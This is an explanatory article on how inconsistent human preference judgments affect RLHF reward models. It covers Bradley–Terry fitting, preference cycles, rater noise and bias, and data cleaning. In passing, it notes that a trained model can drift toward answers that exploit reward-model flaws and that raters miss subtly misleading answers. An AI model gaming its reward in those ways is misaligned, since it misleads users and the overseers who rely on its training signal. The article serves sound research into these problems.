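# Preference reversals in human raters and what reward models should do with them

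## How comparisons become a reward, and what a preference reversal is

A preference reversal is a systematic change in which of two options a person favours when only the question, its format or the other options on offer change. Psychologists and economists have studied reversals since the early 1970s, mostly with bets and consumer goods. Reversals now also matter in artificial intelligence because developers train language models, the systems behind chatbots, on large collections of human judgments about which of two answers is better. The usual way of turning those judgments into a training signal assumes that every answer has one fixed value to the rater, the person judging it. That assumption fails when raters reverse their preferences, and researchers disagree about what the training signal then represents.

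### From a pair of answers to a score

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) divides the training method of the same name, RLHF, into three stages. Developers first take a model trained to predict text and fine-tune it on good answers written by people. They then show raters pairs of the model's answers to the same prompt, record which answer each rater prefers, and use these choices to train a reward model, a second network that gives any answer a single number, its reward. Developers often build the reward model from a language model by replacing the last layer with one that outputs a score. In the third stage, they train the fine-tuned model to produce answers that get high rewards, with a penalty for moving too far from where it started. Without the penalty, the model can drift towards answers that exploit flaws in the reward model and are no better for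 the user.

A developer can also use the same scores with fewer resources by drawing several answers to a prompt and keeping the one with the highest reward. This is called best-of-n sampling if that answer goes straight to the user, and rejection sampling if the developer collects the winning answers and fine-tunes on them. In *Lecture 2* of his course on RLHF, Lambert says rejection sampling usually takes 10 to 30 or more draws per prompt.

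Developers began using comparisons because people find it much easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an ideal one. *Preference Data*, a chapter of Lambert's textbook, describes a five-point scale that runs from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better", and an eight-point scale from Anthropic's early work with no tie option. Developers commonly reduce these grades to a win or loss before training, which discards the strength of the preference. Some raters instead score one answer at a time, from 1 to 5. Most developers keep such ratings only as supplementary data, but the UltraFeedback dataset turns them into comparisons by pairing the top-rated answer to a prompt with a lower-rated one. Outsiders know little about current practice at the large companies, including how far judgments by AI systems have replaced human ones.

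### The Bradley–Terry model

To get from wins and losses to a number per answer, developers need a rule that connects the two. Nearly all of them use one that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Write r(A) for the reward of answer A. The probability that a rater picks A over B is then

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

The same rule is easier to work with in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of a choice. The log-odds of choosing A over B equal r(A) − r(B). If raters pick A 70% of the time, the odds are 7 to 3, so A's reward should be ln(7/3) ≈ 0.85 higher than B's. If they pick A half the time, the two rewards should be equal. Adding ten to every reward changes no prediction, because the differences stay the same, so a reward of 3.2 has no meaning by itself.

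Fitting works by making a loss as small as possible. For each comparison in the data, the loss is

log(1 + exp(r(rejected) − r(chosen)))

which is small when the chosen answer already has much the higher reward and large when it has the lower one. Suppose raters compared A and B a hundred times and chose A in seventy. With equal rewards the average loss is 0.693. With a gap of 0.85 it falls to 0.611, and with a gap of 2 it climbs back to 0.727, because the thirty comparisons that B won now count heavily against the fit. The minimum lies exactly where the predicted rate equals the observed 70%. A real reward model has to do this for a great many pairs at once, and it sees most answers only a few times or never, so it relies on features that answers share. The target is the same.

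Direct preference optimisation is a popular method that trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. Liu and colleagues point out that it keeps the same assumption of one hidden number per answer and the same Bradley–Terry link.

Lambert calls the rule a useful approximation, "not a law of nature". It requires each answer to keep the same number however the developer asks and whatever else is on the screen. Since numbers always fall in order, the preferences must too.

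### An example with three answers

The following data are invented. A user has asked a factual question and a model has produced three answers. S is short and accurate. D is detailed but contains a slip. M is middling and hedged. One rater judges them many times, with long enough gaps to forget the earlier verdicts. Rated alone on a scale from 1 to 7, S gets 5.0 on average and D gets 5.6, and D's lead is typical of most occasions, not the work of a few sevens. Shown two at a time, the answers fare like this:

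| Pair | Winner | Win rate | Log-odds for the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| S and D | S | 70% | 0.847 |
| D and M | D | 70% | 0.847 |
| M and S | M | 60% | 0.405 |

A rater who sees D alone may be impressed by its detail and miss the slip, but notice it when D appears next to S, which has the fact right.

### Three kinds of reversal

The contrast between the ratings and the first row of the table is a reversal by elicitation mode, the way a judgment is asked for. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (2012), in *The Causes of Preference Reversal*, call the principle it violates procedure invariance. Under this principle, which models of rational choice assume, equivalent ways of asking should give the same order of preference. The classic violation comes from betting experiments, recounted in *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026), where more people choose the safer of two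 bets than assign it the higher value. In the three-answer example, the two modes are separate evaluation (each answer alone) and joint evaluation (side by side). A developer who builds training pairs from ratings would record D as the better answer, while one who shows the answers together would record S seven times in ten.

This kind of reversal is undetectable in a dataset that contains only one mode. The Bradley–Terry model can fit the S and D comparisons perfectly, and a different set of numbers can fit the ratings. But no reward can rank S above D and also D above S, so by choosing an interface the developer has chosen one of the two orders, perhaps without noticing.

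Preferences can also reverse when the question stays the same but the set of options changes. Noguchi and Stewart (2018), in *Multialternative Decision by Sampling*, illustrate this with two cars. One uses less fuel, the other costs less, and buyers are indifferent between them. Suppose a third car is added that uses more fuel and costs more than the fuel-efficient one. Hardly anyone should want it, yet adding it makes buyers more likely to choose the fuel-efficient car. Psychologists call this the attraction effect.

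The attraction effect is hard to reconcile with any model that gives each option a single number. The standard extension of Bradley–Terry to larger sets gives each option a share of the choices in proportion to its value. If the first two cars have value 1 and the newcomer 0.25, the shares go from 50% each to 44%, 44% and 11%. The newcomer takes from both in the same proportion, so the odds between the first two don't change, a property called independence of irrelevant alternatives. Adding a car also can't raise the share of one that was already there, a weaker condition called regularity. The attraction effect can violate both. Researchers disagree about how reliable the effect is. In *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making*, Rath, Srinivasan and Srivastava (2025) cite a careful test with films that found no effect, but their own experiments with drawn shapes produced it when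 the added option was clearly worse than one rival and not clearly worse than the other. For AI training, the effect matters most where people see several outputs at once, such as when users of image generators pick one picture from a set.

The remaining kind of reversal can occur without a new question format or a larger set. A person's preferences are transitive if, whenever they prefer A to B and B to C, they also prefer A to C. The rater in the example usually prefers S to D and D to M, but prefers M to S when comparing those two directly. These three preferences form a cycle, so no ranking of S, D and M agrees with all of them.

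No set of rewards can reproduce the rates either, and the proof takes one line. Whatever numbers the answers get,

(r(S) − r(D)) + (r(D) − r(M)) + (r(M) − r(S)) = 0

because each reward appears once with a plus and once with a minus. Under the Bradley–Terry model the three brackets are the three log-odds in the table. Those add up to 2.10. To see how far off the model is, take the first two rows at face value: S must then sit 1.69 above M, which means that S should beat M 84% of the time. The rater picks S over M in 40% of cases. Fitting still returns three numbers, a compromise among the rates.

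Xing (2026) proves the general result in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*. If every pair in a connected set of comparisons has a choice rate strictly between 0 and 100%, rewards that reproduce all the rates exist exactly when the log-odds sum to zero around every loop. This condition is stricter than transitivity. If the rater had chosen S over M 75% of the time, the preferences would be transitive, with S ranked above D and D above M, but the Bradley–Terry model still couldn't fit them, because it requires 84%. The cyclic component is the part of the log-odds that no assignment of rewards can reproduce, and even a rater with a clear ranking can have one.

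In *Lecture 8*, Lambert traces the idea of fitting one reward back to the utility theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern (1947), which shows that a person whose preferences obey a few axioms, including transitivity, acts as if maximising a single quantity. Lambert judges that essentially none of these axioms hold for the preferences that developers collect.

### Reversal and disagreement

So far the reversals have come from one person with inconsistent preferences, but disagreement between consistent people can produce the same data. Suppose four of ten raters rank the answers S, D, M, three rank them D, M, S, and three rank them M, S, D. Each rater's ranking is stable and transitive. In their pooled votes, though, S beats D by seven to three, D beats M by seven to three, and M beats S by six to four, which are the rates in the table. This is Condorcet's paradox, known since the eighteenth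 century. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, use a version in which every majority is two-thirds to show that no reward can fit the pooled preferences of raters who differ.

The ratings can come from the same ten people. Suppose the seven who prefer S each rate it 6 and D 5, while the three who prefer D each rate it 7 and rate S 2, 3 and 3. S then averages 5.0 and D averages 5.6. D's average is higher because the minority feels more strongly, even though no individual rater's preference has reversed.

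To tell whether a preference cycle comes from disagreement among raters or from one rater's inconsistent judgments, a developer has to ask the same rater the same question again, or ask it in another form. The standard pipeline gives no reason to do so. According to *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), it assumes that preference judgments are "method-independent", so that different raters and framings are interchangeable and one judgment per pair is enough. Data collected on that assumption can't show the source of a cycle, yet the two sources call for different remedies. If raters disagree, the developer has to decide whose preferences to follow, and might train separate reward models for different groups or users. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) object in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that this helps only if each user has a stable preference to learn.

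### Four views of the inconsistency

Researchers interpret raters' contradictions in four ways. On the noise view, each answer has one stable reward, and the rater's departures from it are random error that a developer can average away with more data. *Measuring Economic Preferences* adds that even stable preferences with noise need not produce equal rates in choices and valuations. On the bias view, a true reward also exists, but raters' reports of it are systematically distorted, by limited attention and default habits in Xing's model, so the developer has to correct for the distortion. On the signal view, cycles and sensitivity to context are part of the preference itself, and a model should predict the choice in each pair directly. Liu and colleagues describe this approach as using comparisons, rather than scalar rewards, as the basic signal. On the validity view, which Ghafouri and colleagues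 defend, an inconsistent response may mean that the rater had no preference to measure, and developers should check for this before fitting a reward to the response.

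## The view that inconsistency is noise around one reward

The noise view is built into the Bradley–Terry model. On this view, contradictory choices come from the circumstances of single judgments, such as a lapse of attention or a misread line. If that is right, developers need more or cleaner labels, not a new kind of reward model.

### A fixed value and a fresh disturbance

The idea goes back to the psychologist Thurstone, who in the 1920s described a comparison as a contest between two fluctuating impressions. Luce and McFadden later developed it into what economists call random utility. Dong and colleagues write out the version used in RLHF. A rater has a fixed utility for each answer. Each judgment adds a new random disturbance to each utility, and the rater picks the answer with the larger sum. If the disturbances follow a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer right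 tail, the difference between two of them follows a logistic distribution, and the choice probabilities are exactly those of the Bradley–Terry model.

On this account, even a rater with stable values will contradict themselves. They pick the worse answer about 5% of the time when the utility gap is 3, and about 45% of the time when it is 0.2. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) interprets the model this way, with raters least consistent when two answers have similar rewards.

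Noise in the ratings is useful because it lets a developer estimate how much better one answer is than another. If raters always picked the better answer, their comparisons would show only the order of the answers. But raters sometimes pick the worse answer, and they do so more often when the gap is small, so the developer can estimate the gap from how often each answer wins.

### Why random flips preserve the order

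Raters also make slips that have nothing to do with utility, such as clicking the wrong button. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, therefore treat labelling as two steps. The rater first forms a preference according to the Bradley–Terry model, and then some outside factor reverses a share of the labels. Let p be the rate at which A would win without reversals, and e the share of labels that flip. A recorded win for A is either a true win that survived or a true loss that flipped:

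recorded rate = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p)

If p is 70% and e is 0.1, this gives 63% + 3% = 66%. Subtracting one half from both sides shows what flips do in general:

recorded rate − ½ = (1 − 2e)(p − ½)

Every majority shrinks by the same factor, and none reverses as long as e is below one half. Because of the flips, the developer needs more labels. The last column below shows roughly how many independent judgments of a pair it takes for the majority to favour the better answer 95% of the time.

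| Flip rate | Recorded rate when p = 70% | Judgments needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 15 |
| 0.1 | 66% | 25 |
| 0.2 | 62% | 45 |
| 0.3 | 58% | 105 |
| 0.4 | 54% | 420 |
| 0.5 | 50% | no number is enough |

Flips do distort the gaps between rewards. Suppose A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 70% and A beats C 84%, which the Bradley–Terry model fits exactly. Flipping a tenth of the labels changes these rates to 66%, 66% and 78%, and the log-odds around the loop then sum to about 0.08 instead of zero. Flips alone can therefore create a small cyclic component, but not a cycle of majorities, because every pair keeps its winner.

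Training may only require a reward that ranks answers correctly. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* that if a reward ranks all answers as the true reward does, then training against it with the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model yields a model with higher true reward. The optimal trained model multiplies the starting probability of each answer by a factor that grows with its reward, so better answers get larger factors even when the gaps between rewards are wrong.

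### How much random flipping reward models tolerate

Recent experiments support the derivation when the flips are random. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as a stand-in for the rater's true rewards and trained much smaller reward models on its choices. The better answer always won in one condition, while in the other they drew each winner from the Bradley–Terry probabilities, which changed 33.6% of the 300,000 labels. In both conditions, the highest true reward that best-of-n sampling could reach grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, though the noisy results fitted that curve slightly less closely. This growth is slow even with clean labels, since the square-root term rises by only 40% when the data grow from 600 comparisons to 300,000.

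Aouad and colleagues also prove that noise does not change this form of growth. They compare every pair in a set of answers once and score each answer by its share of wins. As the set grows, the true reward of the top-scoring answer approaches the best available. The proof assumes that the labels are independent given the rewards.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports a similar tolerance of random labels on RewardBench, a standard test in which a reward model picks the better of two answers. Accuracy was 80.4% with a quarter of the training labels randomised, 75.7% with half, 72.2% with three quarters and 53.2% with all of them. A random label is right half the time, so with three quarters randomised, about 37% of the labels were wrong.

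### Estimating who is reliable

The simplest remedy for noise is to ask several raters about the same pair and go with the majority. If each rater picks the better answer 70% of the time, a majority of three is right 78% of the time and a majority of five 84%. But a plain vote gives careless raters the same weight as careful ones.

*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) describes two ways to estimate raters' reliability along with the rewards. One uses the flip formula with a separate rate for each rater, and the other multiplies the reward gap by a trust parameter, so that the log-odds become α(r(A) − r(B)). A rater with α = 1 follows the ordinary Bradley–Terry model, one with α = 0 chooses at random, and one with a negative α tends to choose what the others reject. The two methods describe different kinds of carelessness. A rater who flips a tenth of their labels gets even the most obvious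 pair wrong one time in ten, while a rater with a low positive α errs mainly on close pairs.

Comparisons alone can't show which raters are right. If a developer reverses the sign of every reward and every α, all predictions stay the same, so the developer has to assume that most raters are reliable or check them some other way. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) proposes checking them with questions whose answers the developer already knows.

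Many raters label too few pairs to estimate their habits precisely, so *PEBS* (2026) gives each rater calibration parameters and pulls those parameters towards the group average. *Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (2025) gives an example from mental healthcare, where clinicians judged five possible answers to each question. When the model included an offset and a slope for each clinician, the answer that the question's author preferred always ranked in the top three, whereas the ordinary Bradley–Terry model sometimes ranked it last.

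### Losses that allow for errors

A developer who knows the flip rate can instead correct the loss. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the formula for direct preference optimisation. Write L(A) for the usual loss when the label says that A won, and L(B) for the loss when it says that B won. When the recorded winner is A, the corrected loss is

[(1 − e)L(A) − eL(B)] / (1 − 2e)

Suppose A is the correct label. It appears with probability 1 − e, and the wrong label, B, appears with probability e. Averaged over the two cases, the L(B) terms cancel and L(A) remains, so the developer minimises the same loss as with clean labels. According to the guide, most real annotation noise is between 5% and 20%. At higher rates the correction becomes unstable. At e = 0.4 the weights on the two losses are 3 and −2, and at e = 0.5 the formula divides by zero.

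Nishimori and colleagues avoid the need to know e by using symmetric losses, for which ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) is always the same constant K. Here z is the reward gap in favour of the true winner. With flips, the expected loss is

(1 − e)ℓ(z) + eℓ(−z) = (1 − 2e)ℓ(z) + eK

which has its minimum at the same rewards as ℓ(z) alone. The price is that these losses recover the order of the answers and not the size of the gaps.

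They tested the losses on a language model with three billion parameters, using 20,000 comparisons from Anthropic's dataset and a second AI model as judge. The model trained with the ordinary loss beat a reference answer 84.5% of the time. When the researchers flipped 40% of the labels at random, that fell to 79.6%. The corrected loss did about the same (79.7%), even though they gave it the exact flip rate. A symmetric loss reached 82.1%.

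Random flips did far more harm in a small test with pairs of handwritten digits, where the larger digit was the correct choice. Flipping 40% of the labels cut accuracy from 89.8% to 58.3% with the ordinary loss, and from 91.2% to 68.8% with the same symmetric loss. The digit network had more opportunity to memorise wrong labels because it went through its data a hundred times, while the language model went through its data only once.

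### Cleaning the data

Many developers remove suspect labels before training. Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, compared 13 cleaning methods on four datasets. The most consistent one used six public reward models and dropped every pair that more than half of them ranked opposite to the label. Reversing those labels instead was generally worse. On a safety dataset, the trained model's average score rose from 6.3 to 8.5 when they dropped the pairs and fell to 3.2 when they reversed the labels. They also read 50 of the flagged pairs from another dataset and found that many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a vague question. Reversing a label doesn't fix a poor prompt, and some of the original labels were correct.

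Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, cleaned data on a much larger scale. They gathered 40 million pairs from public datasets and kept 26 million. In the first stage, people checked labels under a detailed protocol, using search engines and language models to verify facts and run code. Language models then labelled similar pairs, with the human-checked ones as examples. The team trained a reward model on these pairs, tested it against the human-checked labels and looked for new pairs similar to the ones it got wrong. After eight rounds they had about a million pairs. The second stage was automatic. It kept pairs whose labels agreed with a "gold" reward model, trained only on human-checked pairs, and also with either the best first-stage model or the language models.

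In a test on an earlier version of the data, eight rounds of adding raw pairs raised the average benchmark score only from 70.0 to 72.2. The score reached 79.0 with filtered pairs, and 83.0 when the team also reversed the labels of rejected pairs and put them back. This seems to conflict with Yeh and Li's result, but the quality of the judge probably explains the difference. People agreed with 92% of the reversals that the Skywork filter made, but with only 57% and 61% of those made by two earlier public reward models.

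These gains show that public datasets contain many labels that careful people would reject, but they are weaker evidence that the raters had one stable reward. The Skywork annotators prioritized objective, uncontroversial pairs and discarded those they could not decide. Liu, Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol may miss minority preferences, and they describe the Bradley–Terry model as an approximation to preferences that are partly cyclic. Data filtered this way will look like one reward plus a little noise even if the raters' preferences did not. Yeh and Li also point out that nobody has a ground truth for which labels are errors.

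In early experiments, the Skywork team also noticed that reward models tended to learn spurious features such as text format when trained on a mix of pairs that expressed opposite preferences. Under the noise view, opposite labels should instead cancel and leave the answers with similar rewards. The team considered the finding under-studied and gave no figures. It isn't decisive evidence against the noise view, because random labels can have a similar effect. In *Aligning to Illusions*, rewards followed the length of answers more closely as label swaps increased.

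### The assumption about content

Every result so far in favour of the noise view assumes that errors don't depend on what the answers contain. Xu and colleagues call this assumption ungrounded, and Nishimori and colleagues list it among their limitations, since people probably mislabel similar answers more often than distinct ones. This dependence is fairly harmless, because raters still choose the better answer more often than the worse one as long as the pair's flip rate is below one half.

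Errors that favour one kind of answer are more serious. Suppose that raters skim, and that 60% of labels flip whenever the better answer is the shorter one. If 70% of labels would otherwise favour the better answer, the share falls to 0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 30% = 46%. The worse answer then appears to be preferred, and collecting more labels makes the developer more confident in this mistake.

Xu and colleagues simulated label flips that depended on features such as length. On one dataset, flipping 40% of the labels this way cut the accuracy of ordinary direct preference optimisation from 98.9% to 58.6%. The accuracy of a version corrected for a fixed flip rate fell from 96.8% to 56.8%. Their own method, which estimates a separate flip probability for each pair from its length, stayed at 98.8%. The test favoured this method because the simulated errors had much the same form as the ones it was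 designed to detect.

A developer can turn some directional errors into random ones. For example, a rater might pick the left-hand answer half the time when the right-hand one is better, and otherwise make no mistakes. If the developer shuffles the positions, this becomes an ordinary flip rate of 25%. Shuffling can't remove a preference for long answers, because an answer has the same length in either position. Using many raters doesn't help either if they share the error. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues, with illustrative numbers, that a systematic bias survives averaging, and that shared working conditions can give many raters the same bias. This is its response to the objection that the judgments of distressed raters would be diluted in a large dataset.

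The noise view would be weakened if features of the answers predicted which labels reverse, if the majority switched sides rather than just shrinking when only the question changed, or if a preference cycle persisted as more judgments were collected.

### The three answers as noise

With little data, the noise view can account for the cycle among S, D and M. If the rater had judged each pair only ten times, rates this far from the best-fitting Bradley–Terry model would occur by chance about 6% of the time. With a hundred judgments per pair, the probability is below one in a million. Adding random flips to the model doesn't help explain the cycle, because if S truly beats D and D truly beats M, then S must also beat M in most of the recorded judgments.

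A developer who holds the noise view might drop the M and S pair as unreliable because it has the narrowest majority. A single reward then fits the two remaining rates perfectly, but it implies an 84% win rate for S over M, which the rater's choices contradict.

Symmetric errors also can't explain the ratings, because if S had the higher value, D would not be rated above it on most occasions. A defender of a single reward can reply that the rater overlooks D's slip when D appears alone. That keeps S's value above D's, but the error then depends on what D contains, and averaging more ratings would only confirm D's lead. The reply also doesn't explain why M beat S.

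## The view that inconsistency is a bias with a reward behind it

On the bias view, a rater has a stable reward but misreports it in a predictable direction, so more labels only repeat the mistake. A developer who knew how the rater errs could infer that reward from the rater's choices, just as a shopkeeper can subtract 50 grams from each reading of a scale that always reads 50 grams too heavy.

This view comes from inverse reinforcement learning, a method for inferring what someone wants from what they do. It explains behaviour with two unknowns, a reward and a planner that turns the reward into actions. Most work assumes that the planner makes random errors but picks better options more often, which amounts to the noise view. The bias view builds people's systematic mistakes into the planner.

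### Inferring values from mistakes

Some people smoke every day and wish they could quit. An algorithm that treats their lapses as random error will infer that they prefer smoking, and it will predict their behaviour well. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) use this case in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* to argue for modelling false beliefs and temptation explicitly.

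Hyperbolic discounting models temptation by dividing the value of an outcome d days away by 1 + kd. With k = 1, $100 today is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth 55, so the person takes the $100. If both payments are thirty days further off, the values are 3.23 and 3.44, so the person prefers the $110. The preference reverses as the dates approach, although the person's underlying values stay the same.

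In one test, a simulated person went out to eat three times. They ended up at a donut shop twice and at a vegetarian cafe once, after a detour that avoided walking past the donuts. The algorithm considered combinations of preferences, discounting and noise, and gave a 59% probability that the person preferred the cafe. A version without discounting inferred a preference for donuts and treated the detour as noise. Fifty people who saw the same three trips were almost evenly divided, with 54% thinking the person preferred the cafe and a margin of error of 7 points. Evans and colleagues used these human judgments as their standard, so the test shows that the algorithm's inferences are somewhat like people's.

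*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) describes a general method for interpreting human feedback. The developer identifies the options the person was choosing among and what each would mean for the system's behaviour. The probability that the person chooses an option is then proportional to exp(β × reward), where β measures how reliably they pick the better one. With two options, this is the Bradley–Terry model with rewards scaled by β. The method is more useful for feedback that doesn't look like a choice. For example, someone who switches a robot off has chosen that over letting it continue. According to studies the paper cites, someone who rewards or punishes a robot is comparing its behaviour with what they expected. A high rating for an AI answer might likewise mean that it was better than the rater expected.

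Biased behaviour can reveal more about a person's reward than rational behaviour. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated a driver merging into traffic with four possible rewards, which differed in how much the driver valued speed. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way under all four, so watching them revealed only 0.004 of a possible 1.386 units of information about their reward. A driver who planned only three steps ahead left the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, which revealed 0.696 units, about as much as ruling out two of the four rewards. In small random decision problems, seven of the eight simulated departures from rationality were more informative than perfect rationality at some setting.

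This benefit requires a roughly correct model of the bias. When Chan and colleagues assumed random error but the simulated person was biased, the inferred rewards were often worse than a guess made before seeing any behaviour. In one case, a short-sighted person walked to a small reward because a larger one lay beyond their planning range, and the algorithm inferred that the small reward must be nearly as good. A reward model makes the same mistake when a rater misses an error in an answer. In many of the simulations, though, assuming the right type of bias with the wrong strength still did much better than assuming random error.

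### Attention and defaults

Xing applies the bias view to comparisons of AI answers. For each pair of answers,

observed log-odds = η + β × Δ

Here Δ is the true reward gap, the difference the rater would find after considering everything relevant under the developer's intended criterion. The attention term β is zero or positive and sets how strongly that gap affects the choice. The default η is a pull towards one answer regardless of the gap, for example because of its position or format. If η is zero and β is the same for every pair, the Bradley–Terry model holds and attention only rescales the rewards.

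The equation is based on rational inattention, an economic theory of how people decide when information takes effort to process. Suppose a rater wants to pick the better answer but needs effort κ to process each unit of information. Given the evidence in a particular case, the log-odds of the rater's choice under the best strategy equal a prior leaning plus the true gap divided by κ. Attention is therefore 1/κ, and a difference that takes more effort to find has less influence. Xing applies the same form to overall choice rates, a simplification that the theory motivates but does not strictly imply.

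The equation separates two reasons why raters might split almost evenly. Suppose they choose A over B 55% of the time, which is a log-odds of 0.2. The answers may be close in quality, with a true gap of 0.2 that raters take fully into account (β = 1). Or the true gap may be 2, but only a tenth of it affects the choice (β = 0.1), perhaps because B contains an error that takes ten minutes to check. Fitting a Bradley–Terry model gives a gap of 0.2 in both cases. This is a particular problem for safety, because raters can easily miss the flaws in a fluent but subtly misleading answer.

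A default can also lead most raters to choose the worse answer. If B is longer and that adds 0.5 to its log-odds, A's log-odds in the hidden case fall from 0.2 to −0.3, and raters choose B 57% of the time. A default doesn't always cause a poor fit, either. If attention is equal across pairs and a familiar format gives certain answers a fixed bonus, the Bradley–Terry model fits the choices perfectly but includes the bonus in the reward.

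Even without defaults, low attention makes labels much less useful. When βΔ is small, the better answer's win rate exceeds 50% by about βΔ/4. The random error in a win rate measured over n judgments is about 1/(2√n). The two are equal when

n = 4 / (β²Δ²)

so the number of labels needed grows with one over attention squared. Xing proves a lower bound of the same form for any method that tries to tell which answer is better. The table takes a true gap of 2 and shows roughly how many independent judgments it takes for the majority to favour the better answer 95% of the time.

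| Attention (β) | Win rate of the better answer | Judgments needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 3 |
| 0.1 | 55% | 270 |
| 0.05 | 52.5% | 1,080 |
| 0.025 | 51.2% | 4,330 |

Doubling raters' attention to a hidden difference thus helps about as much as collecting four times as many labels. The result also undermines the common rule of labeling the pairs on which raters split most evenly. Those labels are the most informative under the Bradley–Terry model, but if raters split evenly because they weren't attending to the difference, another label is just random.

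### Different rewards, same choices

The developer observes only the left-hand side of Xing's equation. In the three-answer example, the rater chooses the short accurate answer S over the detailed answer D 70% of the time, a log-odds of 0.847. Here are three ways to get that number:

| Explanation | Gap in favour of S | Attention | Default towards S |
|---|---|---|---|
| S is somewhat better | 0.847 | 1 | 0 |
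| S is far better, but the rater misses most of the difference | 8.47 | 0.1 | 0 |
| D is better, but the rater favours short answers | −1 | 0.5 | 1.347 |

In the last row, 1.347 − 0.5 = 0.847. All three predict a 70% win rate for S, so more votes cannot distinguish them, even though they differ on which answer is better. Xing proves that for any rewards and any levels of attention, some set of defaults will reproduce the data exactly. Training a larger reward model on the same votes leaves the same ambiguity. Without defaults, the majority's choice in each pair must be the better answer, but how much better remains unknown.

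Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove more broadly that any reward is compatible with any behaviour, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and produces that behaviour. Preferring the simplest explanation, which they define as the one with the shortest computer program, doesn't solve the problem, because some absurd explanations are about as short as any can be. For example, the person might want nothing and simply behave this way, want exactly what they do at each moment and pursue it perfectly, or want the opposite and always choose the worst action. And if a sensible reward and planner fit the behaviour, so do the negative of that reward and a planner that minimises instead of maximising, and the program for this pair is only slightly longer.

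Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, less formally, that a realistic account is longer than the absurd ones. It would have to specify, for example, why an irrelevant number sways people's valuations of chocolate more than their valuations of wine. They conclude that inferring a reward requires "normative assumptions" about what people plausibly want or what counts as a mistake, and that observed behaviour alone can't supply these. They compare this to Hume's argument that facts about what is don't settle what ought to be. The bias view may still be workable, because people often agree on whether someone else's choice was a mistake, which suggests that they share such assumptions. But a developer who corrects for bias has to supply some of these assumptions.

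### Learning the bias instead of assuming it

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested how few assumptions are enough to infer rewards from biased behavior. They simulated people moving around small grids with rewards on some squares. Some of the people were short-sighted, some gave in to temptation and some misjudged risks, with and without random error. The researchers trained a neural network to learn how these people chose actions given the rewards. They then inferred the rewards and measured how much true reward someone could earn by acting on these estimates.

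| What the method assumed | Share of the maximum reward, average |
|---|---|
| The person is perfectly rational | 67.0% |
| The person is rational with random error | 79.7% |
| Nothing about the planner, but the rewards in 7,000 of 8,000 tasks are known | 89.5% |
| The person is close to rational, with no known rewards | 86.4% |
| Neither known rewards nor near-rationality | 2.6% |

Learning the bias worked better than assuming the wrong one, but only when the method was given known rewards or started near rationality. The method in the last row learned almost nothing about the reward, which is the kind of failure that Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem predicts. It was still the best at predicting behaviour. For a perfectly rational person on new grids, it predicted 72.4% of actions correctly, against 63.6% for the version that started near rationality. A developer who compared the two by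 predictive accuracy would therefore have picked the one that was worse at learning the reward.

Learning the planner also reduced performance. For a perfectly rational person, inference with an exact planner earned 98.1% of the maximum reward, while the network trained on known rewards earned 86.9%. Shah and colleagues concluded that the loss from approximate planning outweighed the gain from learning the bias, and they recommended combining data with what psychologists know about human biases. They also assumed that a person has the same bias in every task, which they call a strong assumption. Like Chan and colleagues, they tested only simulated people, because a real person's true reward is unknown and the inferred reward can't be checked against it.

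### Whether there is a reward to recover

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, question whether there is a reward behind the bias for a developer to find. They criticize preference purification, a practice in economics that treats inconsistent choices as mistakes and tries to reconstruct what the person would have chosen without those mistakes. They argue that this practice pictures a human being as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. Economists study the psychology of the shell but assume that the agent inside has consistent preferences.

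Their leading example is an experiment with coffee mugs. Students choosing between a mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12, while students who already had the mug and could sell it valued it at $7.12. Both groups had the same choice of leaving with a mug or money, so the difference looks irrational. Psychologists can explain it by the fact that people weigh losses more heavily than gains. But this doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low, and there may be no correct value for a bias model to recover.

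Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, replies that purification doesn't need an inner rational agent. It can rest on structural rationality, the requirement that a person's attitudes fit together. Thoma (2026), in *The precision fallacy*, similarly treats purified preferences as the ones a person should have, but argues that the project still fails. Suppose someone compares three flats, C, D and E, on size, commute and closeness to nature. Each flat beats one of the others on two of the three criteria, and the person prefers D to C, E to D and C to E. Consistency requires them to revise at least one of these preferences, but rational choice theory and their own desires may leave open which one. Until they decide, there may be no fact about which flat is best for them.

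The objection is much weaker when the options have an objective ranking. Infante and colleagues accept that a customer who picks the more expensive of two energy tariffs for the same supply has made a mistake. Many comparisons of AI answers are similar, since whether a statement is true doesn't depend on how the rater feels about it. Xing's definition of the true reward extends this to other cases by letting the developer choose the criterion. A reward then exists wherever that criterion ranks the answers, but it measures how well they meet the developer's standard, which may not be what the rater wants. For tone, humour or the right amount of detail, a developer who claims to be correcting raters' mistakes may be replacing their preferences.

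### Data that can separate value from bias

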